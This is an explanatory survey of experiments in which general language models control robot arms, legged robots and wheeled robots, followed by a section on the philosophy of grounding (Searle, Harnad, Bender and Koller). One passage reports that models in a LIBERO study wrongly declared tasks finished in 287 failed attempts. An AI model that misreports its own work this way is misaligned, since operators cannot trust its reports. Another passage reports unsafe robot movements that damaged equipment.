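In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023) gave GPT-4 no ready-made movements to use. They prompted it to specify the whole path of a robot arm's gripper as a dense sequence of positions, with no examples in the prompt and no training on robot data. GPT-4 received only text. It could look up an object by name, and separate vision models returned the object's position, orientation and size as numbers.

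Each point on the path consisted of three coordinates and a rotation about the vertical axis, and GPT-4 also decided when to open or close the gripper. Ordinary software then moved the arm from point to point. For this the software has to solve a problem called inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put the gripper where it should be. Take a flat arm with a 40-centimetre upper arm and a 30-centimetre forearm, reaching for a point 50 centimetres from the shoulder. The law of cosines gives the angle at the elbow:

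cos(elbow) = (40² + 30² − 50²) / (2 × 40 × 30) = 0

so the elbow has to bend at a right angle. A real arm has more joints and often several solutions, but the calculation needs no learning.

GPT-4 did better when it wrote a program to calculate the path than when it wrote out the numbers. For a circle 10 centimetres wide, the program is short:

```
for k in range(41):
    a = 2 * pi * k / 40
    move_to(x + 0.05 * cos(a), y + 0.05 * sin(a), z)
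```

Without it, the model would have to predict 123 coordinates token by token. For intricate shapes such as circles and stars, programs succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 10% for lists of numbers.

Kwon and colleagues assembled 30 everyday tasks from other robotics papers, such as opening a bottle and wiping a plate with a sponge. In simulation, with exact object positions, their method succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 22.0% for Code as Policies with its original prompt. Code as Policies was nearly perfect at picking things up and putting them down, but it failed at the more complex tasks.

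In their review *Foundation Model Driven Robotics*, Khan, Waheed and Moon (2025) make the common assumption that language models alone do not inherently understand metric quantities, sensor data or physical dynamics. GPT-4's results are evidence against this, since it knew at least enough about centimetres to complete more than half of the tasks from text alone. But its errors do fit their view. Inaccurate gripper positions caused 48.3% of the failures, while wrong plans caused 25.9%.

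One such failure was in picking up a bowl. GPT-4 always aimed first at the centre, where there is nothing to hold. After each failed attempt, it received the bowl's movements as numbers, detected the failure and planned again. On the third attempt of one trial, it gripped the rim. Replanning raised the success rate for the bowl from zero to one trial in five.

### Naming one gripper target at a time

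A model can also choose a single movement, observe the result and then choose the next. RT-2, from Google DeepMind, did this with movements written as text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, started from multimodal models that answered questions about pictures. They added robot recordings to the training data in the same format, with a question about what the robot should do and an answer made of numbers. One such answer is:

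`1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255`

The first number in an RT-2 command signals whether to end the task. The next three move the gripper along three directions, the following three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 equal steps, numbered 0 to 255, so values near 128 mean almost no change. If the range were 10 centimetres either way, step 136 would move the gripper about 7 millimetres one way and step 124 would move it about 3 millimetres the other way.

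RT-2 represented robot commands as ordinary tokens. One version used its existing tokens for whole numbers, and another reassigned its 256 least common tokens. During robot tasks, the software allowed only tokens that formed a valid action, so RT-2 could not reply with ordinary text.

Even with actions written as text, the model still needed robot data. Nothing on the web connects the token "136" with a small movement of one particular arm, and the model had never seen how a scene changes when that arm moves. Brohan and colleagues taught it the connection using demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen.

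The researchers then ran about 6,000 trials to find out what each kind of data contributed. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, a much smaller network trained on the same demonstrations. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often. On instructions that required knowledge from the web, such as moving an apple to a number or a can to the person with glasses, its best version succeeded more than three times as often. It could use that knowledge to choose a rock as an improvised hammer, but it learned no motions beyond those in the kitchen recordings.

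In the past year, some general models have begun to manage without such recordings. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three multimodal models a single command, which moves one or both of a simulated robot's grippers to a new position. They offered no command for picking or placing, because that would do part of the job outside the model. Ordinary software plans the joint movements, or returns an error message if the target is impossible. After each move, it returns new camera images and the distance by which the gripper missed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 0.88%. Astra's average was higher than that of any of 40 trained robot policies. Both models used the same command and software, so the difference between them must come from the models.

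This channel is also the easiest to move from one robot to another. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a model that uses it to a puppeteer. A list of trained skills normally needs new data for each kind of robot, but such a model needs only a connection to the robot's sensors and motors, which a software update could provide for any machine on the internet. Isola counts slow replies and doubtful reliability as current limitations but expects that both can be overcome. Text-only models could use the same command, but Zhang and colleagues' system depends on camera images, so its results do not carry over to text-only models.

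### Commanding the joints

The last channel also removes the geometry, and the model sets a target angle or a torque (a twisting force) for every joint. The two differ more than they seem to. Suppose a robot holds a full mug weighing 0.7 kilograms at the end of a level forearm 30 centimetres long, and ignore the weight of the arm. The elbow motor has to supply

0.7 × 9.81 × 0.30 = 2.1 newton-metres

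If the model specifies 10% too little torque, the mug will sink about 2 centimetres in a fifth of a second. Raising the forearm 60 degrees from horizontal halves the torque needed, so the correct value changes throughout the movement.

With a target angle, a simple controller works out the torque many times a second:

torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) − d × speed

where k and d are constants. If k is 40 newton-metres per radian, the forearm settles about 3 degrees below its target and stays there. The controller corrects for the weight of the mug without anyone having told it what the mug weighs.

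In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4, with no extra training, read a walking robot's measurements as text and wrote a target angle for each joint. Its prompt explained the task, the meaning of every input and output, the order of the joints and the rest of the control system. This is probably the closest any early experiment came to a text-only model moving a body by itself, though a controller still converted these angles into torques.

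Others avoided joint commands. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SayTap*, argued that target angles and torques were hard for language models, and had a model write which feet of a four-legged robot should touch the ground at each moment. In this notation, with 1 for a foot on the ground, a trot could be:

```
front left   1111100000
front right  0000011111
rear left    0000011111
rear right   1111100000
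```

In a system that Tang and colleagues built, a language model wrote a pattern and a trained controller turned it into joint commands. The model wrote the correct pattern more than half the time, and the system solved 10 more of 30 tasks than the other designs they tried. *Real-World Robot Applications of Foundation Models* (2024), a review, found only a few attempts to use foundation models for low-level control. Berman and colleagues reported in 2026 that newer multimodal models still mostly fail when they control a legged robot's joints directly.

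A language model's failure to set joint torques is weak evidence against general intelligence, because people don't consciously choose the force in each muscle either. A teleoperator often steers only the gripper and leaves the joints to software, so asking the model for gripper targets is a fairer way to compare it with a human operator than asking it for torques.

### Putting the scene into words

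SayCan gave PaLM almost no description of the scene. The instruction and the list of steps so far were enough to choose the next skill, but would not be enough to specify a gripper position.

Object coordinates are the most common substitute for sight. In Kwon and colleagues' system, a vision model outlined the object in the picture, and a depth camera measured how far away it was. The software then converted pixels into metres. If a camera points straight down from 50 centimetres and has a focal length of 600 pixels, something 120 pixels to the right of the centre is

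120 × 50 / 600 = 10 centimetres

to the right. The model then receives a line such as "mug: centre (0.42, −0.10, 0.05), size 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.10". An outline that is 10 pixels off moves the mug by almost a centimetre, which can be enough for the gripper to miss the handle.

A table of states can describe the robot's own body in text with little loss because the measurements are already numbers. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, the table needs 12 angles and 12 speeds, plus the tilt of the body and a few other values.

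Rooms are harder to describe in numbers, so some systems use captions. In *LangNav* (2023), image-captioning and object-detection software described the view around a simulated robot at every step, and a language model picked the next move from the descriptions and the route so far. The researchers had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of the task. With only 10 to 100 expert routes to learn from, this worked better than methods that used visual features directly. Captions also have the advantage that "a doorway on the left" reads the same in a simple simulation and a realistic one.

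The drawback is that somebody has to decide what to mention before anyone knows what will matter. A bounding box describes a bowl in the same form as a cake and leaves out the bowl's rim. Kwon and colleagues let GPT-4 ask for parts of objects, but the detector often failed to find them, including the rim of a bowl and the slot of a toaster.

Better scene descriptions reduce this problem. In one test, Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with text from Gemini 3.1, the best of their models at answering questions about pictures. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions because they had picked up too little spatial detail from the images, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. For walking robots, a compass heading in degrees helped more than most of the visual aids, although it added only one number to the text.

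## How well do general models control robots they were not trained on?

The general models in these experiments receive camera images, so the results show whether a model without robot training can control a robot, but not whether a text-only model can.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a public robot benchmark and could not rule out that its training data included material about that benchmark.

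### Different bodies and different controls

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies on several robot bodies. The simplest were simulated devices, such as a pendulum that the model had to balance and a one-legged hopping robot. The others were a simulated arm, a simulated humanoid, and simulated and real versions of the four-legged Unitree Go2.

A model could set the motor forces at every step, write a Python program to set them, steer a pretrained network, or design and train its own. Except in the arm tests, the simulator paused until the model replied, so the results for legged robots show what the models could do if they answered instantly.

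Berman and colleagues combined all the results except those from the navigation tests into one score. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model in the test, scored lowest, at 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389. The score averages jobs as different as balancing a pendulum and putting a plate on a stove, so it is useful mainly for ranking models. Newer models improved most steadily at steering trained networks, but some were no better than their predecessors at setting forces directly.

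The pendulum is a standard exercise, and the models' training data probably included many solutions to it. The researchers therefore invented a pinball-like game in which two flippers have to keep a ball in the air. Every model did badly when it moved the flippers itself. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a network that played competently, although it did relatively poorly with the other kinds of control. A model's rank under one kind of control therefore does little to predict its rank under another.

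Legged robots were harder to control. Claude Opus 4.6, setting the motor forces directly, kept the four-legged robot on its feet but could not make it stand up, including in trials that started with the robot on its back. The humanoid has 29 joints, against 12 for the four-legged robot, and no model got it up from the floor, either by writing a program or by training a network in a four-hour session. Newer models were better at keeping it upright once it was standing.

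Newer models still have this problem. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (October 2026) described a set of simulated robot tasks on which three frontier models failed every test. On 25 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 32% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra 12%, and success rates fell as the number of joints rose. With humanoids, the two OpenAI models earned no points, and Opus 5.5 succeeded only at football, where it kicked the ball while the robot was falling over.

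### Steering a trained controller

A trained controller can take over the balancing. In the navigation tests, a model set the four-legged robot's walking and turning speeds, and a trained network moved the legs. The eleven tasks included finding a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 points out of 100.

Berman and colleagues also tried a few runs on the real Go2. No model completed a loop of the office corridors, usually because it missed a turn or lost track of its position. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast had to find the table with the X, which was reflected in a glass door. It drove the robot at the door, and the researchers stopped the robot before it hit the glass.

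For the arm, the trained controller was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. At each step it proposed a movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. Every language model succeeded far more often this way than when it moved the arm by itself. But on the 40 standard tasks, which MolmoAct could already do, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

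The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Several of the combinations completed some of them, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

Whether a supervisor is worth having therefore depends on how often the job is new. Suppose a trained policy completes 80% of familiar jobs and no new ones, while the same policy under supervision completes 60% and 20%. If a share *x* of the jobs is new, supervision is better when

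60(1 − x) + 20x > 80(1 − x)

which means when more than half of the jobs are new. On a production line that repeats a few movements, this supervisor would only do harm.

More recent combinations look better. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. Astra corrected the target and moved the arm into position, and π0.5 then carried out the contact. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of tasks from RoboDojo, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. Over 50 attempts, it used 625 million tokens, down from 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the arm alone but still 12.5 million per attempt.

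In the same study, Astra successfully followed route instructions through simulated buildings 92% of the time. It found the target object in 82% of searches, although it made long detours.

### Moving the gripper without a trained policy

Without MolmoAct, the models in Berman and colleagues' arm tests had to choose each gripper movement themselves. The tests used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the objects' coordinates.

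Each model made 200 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 11 of them (5.5%), and many models completed none, but the newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grasp the right object.

By October some models were completing a substantial share of such tasks. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, gave six newer models ten long tasks from LIBERO. The model named a position for the gripper, software moved it there in a straight line, and the model received two new pictures. Each model made 100 attempts at its highest reasoning setting, with these results:

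| Model | Success | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | $7.09 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43% | $7.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | $1.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | $1.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% | $5.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | $0.29 |

The jump from 5.5% to 44% is not a clean measure of progress, because the tasks and the commands differed, and Espinola and colleagues also gave the models eight general tips on handling objects. The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence, since both had the same tasks, commands and tips. (Opus 5 did best at the medium setting, with 12%.)

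Some tasks were much harder than they sound. Across all models and reasoning settings, the models put two groceries in a basket in 50% to 58% of attempts, but put a mug in a microwave and closed the door in only one of 180. They never managed to place two particular mugs on two particular plates, or to place a mug on a plate and a pudding to its right. In 287 of the 1,400 failed attempts, the model wrongly declared the job finished. In one case, Opus 5.5 had put the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket but left the alphabet soup on the table.

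The wrapper causes part of the problem. Espinola and colleagues found that the gripper moved only 64% to 72% of the requested distance on average. If every move fell short by a third, a 10-centimetre move would end 3.3 centimetres from its target. A second command would leave the gripper 1.1 centimetres away and a third 4 millimetres, which might be close enough to grasp a mug. The model would then need three calls for a move that should take one, and it has only 80 for the whole task. Opus 5.5 mentioned moves that fell short in 88% of its notes on its failures.

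### Against policies trained for the benchmark

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, and its public leaderboard lists 40 policies trained on robot data. Astra averaged 22.48% over 50 attempts at each task, higher than all 40 policies. The best-ranked of them, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%.

The averages conceal very different strengths:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
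| Generalisation (standard and randomised scenes) | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended, or specified in words or pictures | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra did well on tasks where the hard part was working out what to do. It succeeded 40% of the time at arranging blocks to solve an equation, a task at which no trained policy ever succeeded. It also succeeded 40% of the time at stacking blocks as a sentence described, compared with 2.7% for the best trained policy.

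Astra did badly on tasks that required exact movements. It never inserted test tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, and it built a tower once in 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 79%. In a task based on a mahjong move, Astra picked out the right tile in a recorded attempt but never completed the task in 50 attempts, while one policy completed it in 90%.

The ranking depends on the open-ended tasks. Without them, Astra would average 20.4% over the other four kinds of task and DM0.5 would average 23.7%. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trained policies may have had no training data for the eight open-ended tasks, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair as a contest between engineering methods. But these tasks are arguably the most relevant to the thesis about general models, because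 a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would often get instructions that nobody had recorded demonstrations for.

Astra also had more information than the policies did. Its prompt described each task and how the benchmark scores it, for example that a picked-up object has to rise at least 10 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues took the policies' results from the leaderboard and did not rerun the policies with this text. Policies that learn from short instructions might not have been able to use it, but that is a guess.

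The other two general models did much worse with the same command. DeepSeek-Flash succeeded in 1.92% of 420 trials. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 0.88%, with no successes in generalisation, precision or long sequences. So the result shows only that one general model could compete with trained policies.

### Changing the commands

Astra scored 35.67% on the same benchmark after Guo and colleagues changed its wrapper. Their system, RoboDawn, accepts short, game-like commands, such as moving the left arm a few centimetres along one axis or turning the gripper. It also gives the model a grid for locating things in the pictures. On RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, removing the grid reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 47.0% to 32.4%.

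Some of the improvement on RoboDojo may come from allowing more commands instead of better ones. With 60 commands per attempt, Astra succeeded 23.7% of the time, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure, and it needed 240 to reach 35.7%. The two limits are not directly comparable, because one of Zhang and colleagues' commands could move and turn both arms at once. (With a recorded demonstration in the prompt, RoboDawn reached 47.17%.)

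RoboDawn also reports less extreme differences between models. On RoboTwin 2.0, with one demonstration each, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 14.4% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 43.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.2% and Astra 73.6%, so several models could evidently control the robot to some extent.

Two November studies of wrappers suggest that general models have more trouble determining where the gripper should go than getting it there. *JustRUA* (2026) reports that commands that merely restate Astra's moves at a higher level add little, while code that computes where to move helps a lot. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that success depended more on estimating the target's position accurately than on generating the joint movements or the path.

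The wrapper also determines what the model can remember. Astra scored below DM0.5 on RoboDojo's memory tasks, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the score partly reflects their software, which kept only the two most recent sets of pictures. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) on RoboMME, a benchmark of memory tasks. (A VLM is a model that accepts pictures and text.) The best trained policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%.

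People scored 90.5% on RoboMME, so Astra roughly matched them. But the people chose from ready-made skills while Astra moved the gripper itself, and the simulator waited for each of Astra's replies, so this is a rather loose comparison with a human teleoperator.

### On real robots

Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on the real-robot version of RoboDojo but stopped because the model repeatedly issued unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt. The researchers kept records of 33 trials on 12 tasks, and one trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a full success. These trials are a selection from around the time the testing stopped, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The researchers had the impression that Astra interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

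In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) set up 16 household tasks for two real robot arms, then copied them closely in a simulator. Astra attempted each task three times with the real arms and three times in the simulator. It received pictures from three cameras, but the arms had no force sensors. It could set how far each gripper opened but not how hard it squeezed.

| What the task requires | Example | Real robot | Simulator |
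| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasping in a suitable place and lining things up | Nesting one cup in another | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Controlling force as well, during one continuous contact | Pulling out a drawer and pushing it back | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlling force while letting go and taking hold again | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |

A bottle cap needs more turning than the gripper can do in one grasp, so the robot has to turn the cap, let go, move back and grip again without losing progress. Astra sometimes turned the cap but never got it off. There were only 12 real attempts at tasks of this kind, and a model that succeeds 22% of the time would still fail all 12 about one time in twenty.

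Success also varied a lot between tasks with similar demands. Astra poured marbles from one cup to another and handled an orange without damaging it in all three real attempts at each task. It failed every time with jelly and with the cap of a marker pen. The simulator results matched the real ones for ten of the 16 tasks and differed by one success for the other six. This is some evidence that simulated benchmarks reflect real performance, at least for slow tasks with a single model.

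Smaller tests on real robots show a similar range. In *Embo-Harness*, the model succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts across four tasks. With Guo and colleagues' wrapper, Gemini 3.8 Flash put a block in a basket nine times out of ten and stacked blocks five times out of ten, but never folded a cloth neatly enough to count as a success. Systematic comparisons of models on the same physical arms are still limited, according to *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026).

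Controlling a wheeled robot requires much less precision. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, had GPT-5.1 control a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and asked it to find and touch a plush penguin. The model could drive forwards or backwards for a chosen number of seconds, or turn by a chosen number of degrees, and received one new picture after each command. It succeeded in four of five attempts. In the fifth, the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensor to detect.

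When the task was to find the penguin and knock it over, GPT-5.1 succeeded twice, reached the penguin once without toppling it, and failed to find it twice. In one successful run it drove into the penguin, reversed to look, saw it was still standing and hit it again.

GPT-5.1 tended to drive forwards before it had turned to face the target, so the robot approached in a spiral. If the penguin is 1 metre away and 20 degrees to the left, driving 60 centimetres ahead leaves it 45 degrees to the left and probably outside the camera's view. When this happened in one run, GPT-5.1 correctly inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned towards it. Later in the same run, it lost sight of the penguin again and set off towards a different one in the background. Ten scored attempts with one model are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a general model can direct a simple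 real robot without robot-specific training by the researchers.

### Programming an unfamiliar robot

Before a model can control a robot, someone has to connect it to the robot's motors and sensors. This was surprisingly difficult for participants in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first using the manufacturer's handheld controller, then using a program they wrote, and finally by having the robot find the ball by itself. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

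The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was greatest in connecting to the robot and its sensors, because the online instructions were plentiful and partly wrong. The other team rejected the easiest method after reading incorrect information, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

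The team with Claude still made simple mistakes. They told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot before it reached the table.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not do the job alone, and like the team without Claude it had trouble even connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, these were the total times:

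| | Time for the four shared tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone (three trials) | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 also needed only 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth of what the team with Claude wrote. The comparison with two teams of four beginners is rough, but luck alone probably doesn't explain a factor of 19.

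These tasks are mostly software work, such as connecting to a camera, reading a distance sensor, and writing a program that detects a ball. The manufacturer's own controller moved the legs, and Ilie and colleagues did not test low-level control. The results therefore support claim B mainly in the form that already holds for software, here applied to software that connects to a robot.

Opus 4.7 failed to bring back the ball. Its program got the robot into position behind the ball to knock it home, but then pushed the ball with too little control. The human teams had not managed to program this either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did. People steering the same robot with the handheld controller could nudge the ball home after some practice, by watching where it rolled and correcting the next push.

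### Robots as tools

In the September 2026 essay, Isola extends this kind of progress to a broader view of robots as one more tool for general models, like a calculator, a search engine or a computer. Today, robot intelligence mostly runs on the robot, and adding it takes deliberate engineering. A general model runs in a data centre, so an improved model could start controlling a car and a factory arm on the same day, without new chips or sensors in either.

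Isola's prediction is mainly about how fast the ability would spread, and it could hold even if general models are no better than specialised ones. Isola writes that robots controlled by a language model are "still far less performant than dedicated solutions", which fits Astra's results on RoboDojo's precision tasks. Project Fetch provides some evidence that the ability could spread quickly, since human teams took hours to connect a computer to an unfamiliar robot and Opus 4.7 took minutes.

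Isola adds that uncertain reliability matters most where mistakes are dangerous, and that hackers could exploit the connection a general model uses to operate a robot.

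## Can a model understand the physical world without having sensed it?

People who discuss whether AI needs a body often conflate the claim that a system needs a body to understand the physical world with the claim that it needs one to do physical work. But understanding a task is different from being able to do it. A vending machine makes coffee without understanding it, and someone paralysed from the neck down may understand coffee very well but be unable to make a cup. The claim about work is trivially true, because physical work requires something that can move objects. A more interesting version is that a system that learned everything from text would still do physical work badly after engineers gave it cameras and arms.

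We can learn little about understanding from robot experiments, because a robot might stack bowls without understanding what it is doing. Most of these experiments also use models trained on images, so they don't isolate what a model can learn from text. The evidence therefore comes mainly from philosophy and from studies of the internal workings of models trained on text.

### A rule book and a robot

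The best-known argument that a program cannot understand anything predates language models. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about stories. If a story said that a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story never mentioned this.

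Searle imagines being locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing he can't read and a rule book in English. People pass in sheets of Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, the people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer following the same rules would do, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

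An obvious objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another objection, which Searle calls the robot reply, closely resembles the thesis about actuators and feedback loops. It says that a computer would really understand if it were inside a robot and its program controlled a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that by adding causal contact with the outside world, the reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of the ones he passes out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this.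 He follows the rules as before and understands nothing, including the fact that he is in a robot.

A language model in a wrapper program is in much the same position. It receives and returns tokens, whatever those tokens control. The same is true of a multimodal model, because pictures also reach it as strings of numbers. So if Searle is right, adding a camera would not make a model understand, and a text-only model is no further from understanding than a multimodal one.

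But Searle's robot walks, hammers nails and eats. He disputes only whether anything in it understands, and his argument gives no reason to expect it to do these things badly. He even grants that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with a mind until we found out how it worked. The argument therefore does not count against claims B and C. Like Block's machine that looks everything up, it matters to claim A only if general intelligence requires more than matching what people can do.

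Even as an argument about understanding, Searle's Chinese room relies heavily on picturing the man at work. GPT-3 uses roughly all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. At one multiplication a second, the man would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. Searle's point is about principle, so this does not refute him. But it makes intuitions from imagining oneself in the room a poor guide, since nobody can imagine such a process as a whole.

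Searle regarded brains as machines that think because of their biology, and he left open whether other materials could have the same powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's real target as functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by what they are made of.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

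The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem in 1990 and proposed a solution. He imagined a system that has never learned any language and is given a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can look up any word, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so it never learns what any of them refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and "grounding" is now the usual name for the connection between words and what they refer to.

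Harnad's solution was to ground a small set of words through the senses and build the rest from them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes two kinds of sensory representation that he thought this required. One is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses, and the other keeps only the features that distinguish one category from others, such as whatever all horses share and cows lack. In Harnad's example, a child who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can recognise a zebra after hearing only that it is a horse with stripes.

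Harnad thinks the robot makes a difference, which Searle denies. *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which Harnad calls T2 and T3. To pass T2, a machine must use words as well as people do. To pass T3, it must also match what people can do with the things those words refer to. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad objects that language models pass T2 by "cheating with a superhuman database of texts". People with senses wrote those texts, so the grounding is theirs and not the model's.

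A language model can train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, estimates that someone reading day and night would get through 130 million words a year. At that rate, reading the roughly 500 billion words GPT-3 trained on would take about 3,800 years. Ng thinks this volume partly makes up for the model's lack of senses, though he still calls a world seen only through text impoverished.

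More text alone doesn't answer Harnad, because a longer dictionary still defines words only with other words. But texts contain more information about things than his thought experiment suggests. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite a 2017 result in which researchers matched words across languages using separate texts in each, with no list of translations. This works because the words for similar things are related in similar ways in both languages. An English reader with enough Chinese text and patience could therefore learn a good deal of Chinese from the text alone. Harnad's problem remains for a system with no first language. Whether such a system can understand the physical world depends on how much of the world's structure shows up in writing.

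In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, vision software connected the word "mug" to actual mugs and sent GPT-4 their coordinates as text. The grounding was therefore in the combined system but not in GPT-4 itself, so the earlier objection about the whole system applies here too.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages in English through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never been on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself.

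Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment, which learns language only from intercepted messages, to be found out eventually. They argued that if it were asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, it would have no idea what a coconut is and would produce nothing useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models already gave plausible replies to questions like this, so they rewrite the story to let the octopus go undetected for good. Their version keeps the claim that the octopus lacks meaning but drops the prediction that its replies would expose it.

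Piantadosi and Hill consider a harder request, to pick out the coconut from a pile of objects. The octopus fails, and they agree that it lacks part of what people mean by "coconut", but they deny that it lacks meaning altogether. Some meaningful words, such as "justice", have nothing to point at. Others seem to get their meaning from elsewhere even when there is something to point at. The meaning of "postage stamp" is, roughly, that one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. The meaning can't be a list of the things that count as stamps, because we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, larger than a house, or only online, and nobody has considered all of these in advance.

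On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and what it refers to is only one optional part of that meaning. Most people who use the equation *f = ma* could not say what mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them. People used the word "water" meaningfully long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched its meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think that senses would enrich a language model's concepts in the same way.

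Whether text contains the right relations is then a question for experiment. They are optimistic because thought produced the text, as gravity produces the moon's movements, and astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from those movements. They also cite a 1980 physics result showing that a series of single measurements over time can be enough to reconstruct the shape of a system that varies in several dimensions. Text might likewise record only part of a thought and still allow a reader to recover much of the structure of that thought. The analogy shows only that this is possible, and gives no estimate of how much of the concept of a coconut can be recovered from text.

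A robot's concept of a coconut has to include what one looks like. A text-only model can supply some of this, since many people have written that coconuts are brown, hairy and about the size of a head, and a wrapper could pass that description to software that searches the camera image. The octopus also differs from a model in a wrapper because it receives only what the castaways choose to write to each other. If one of them built the catapult and reported that the arm had snapped, the octopus would have learned something from the world, though only through words.

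### How a string of numbers could refer to a dog

A language model turns each token into a vector. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of these vectors could be about something, such as dogs, independently of the people who read the output. They find that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things: connecting a word to the thing itself, to sensations, to other words, to what a conversation partner has understood, or to entries in a database. They think only the first could make a vector about something, because the others merely connect one representation to another. They object to Harnad's solution, which connects words to sensations, for the same reason. A stored image of a dog is one more internal state, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a dog.

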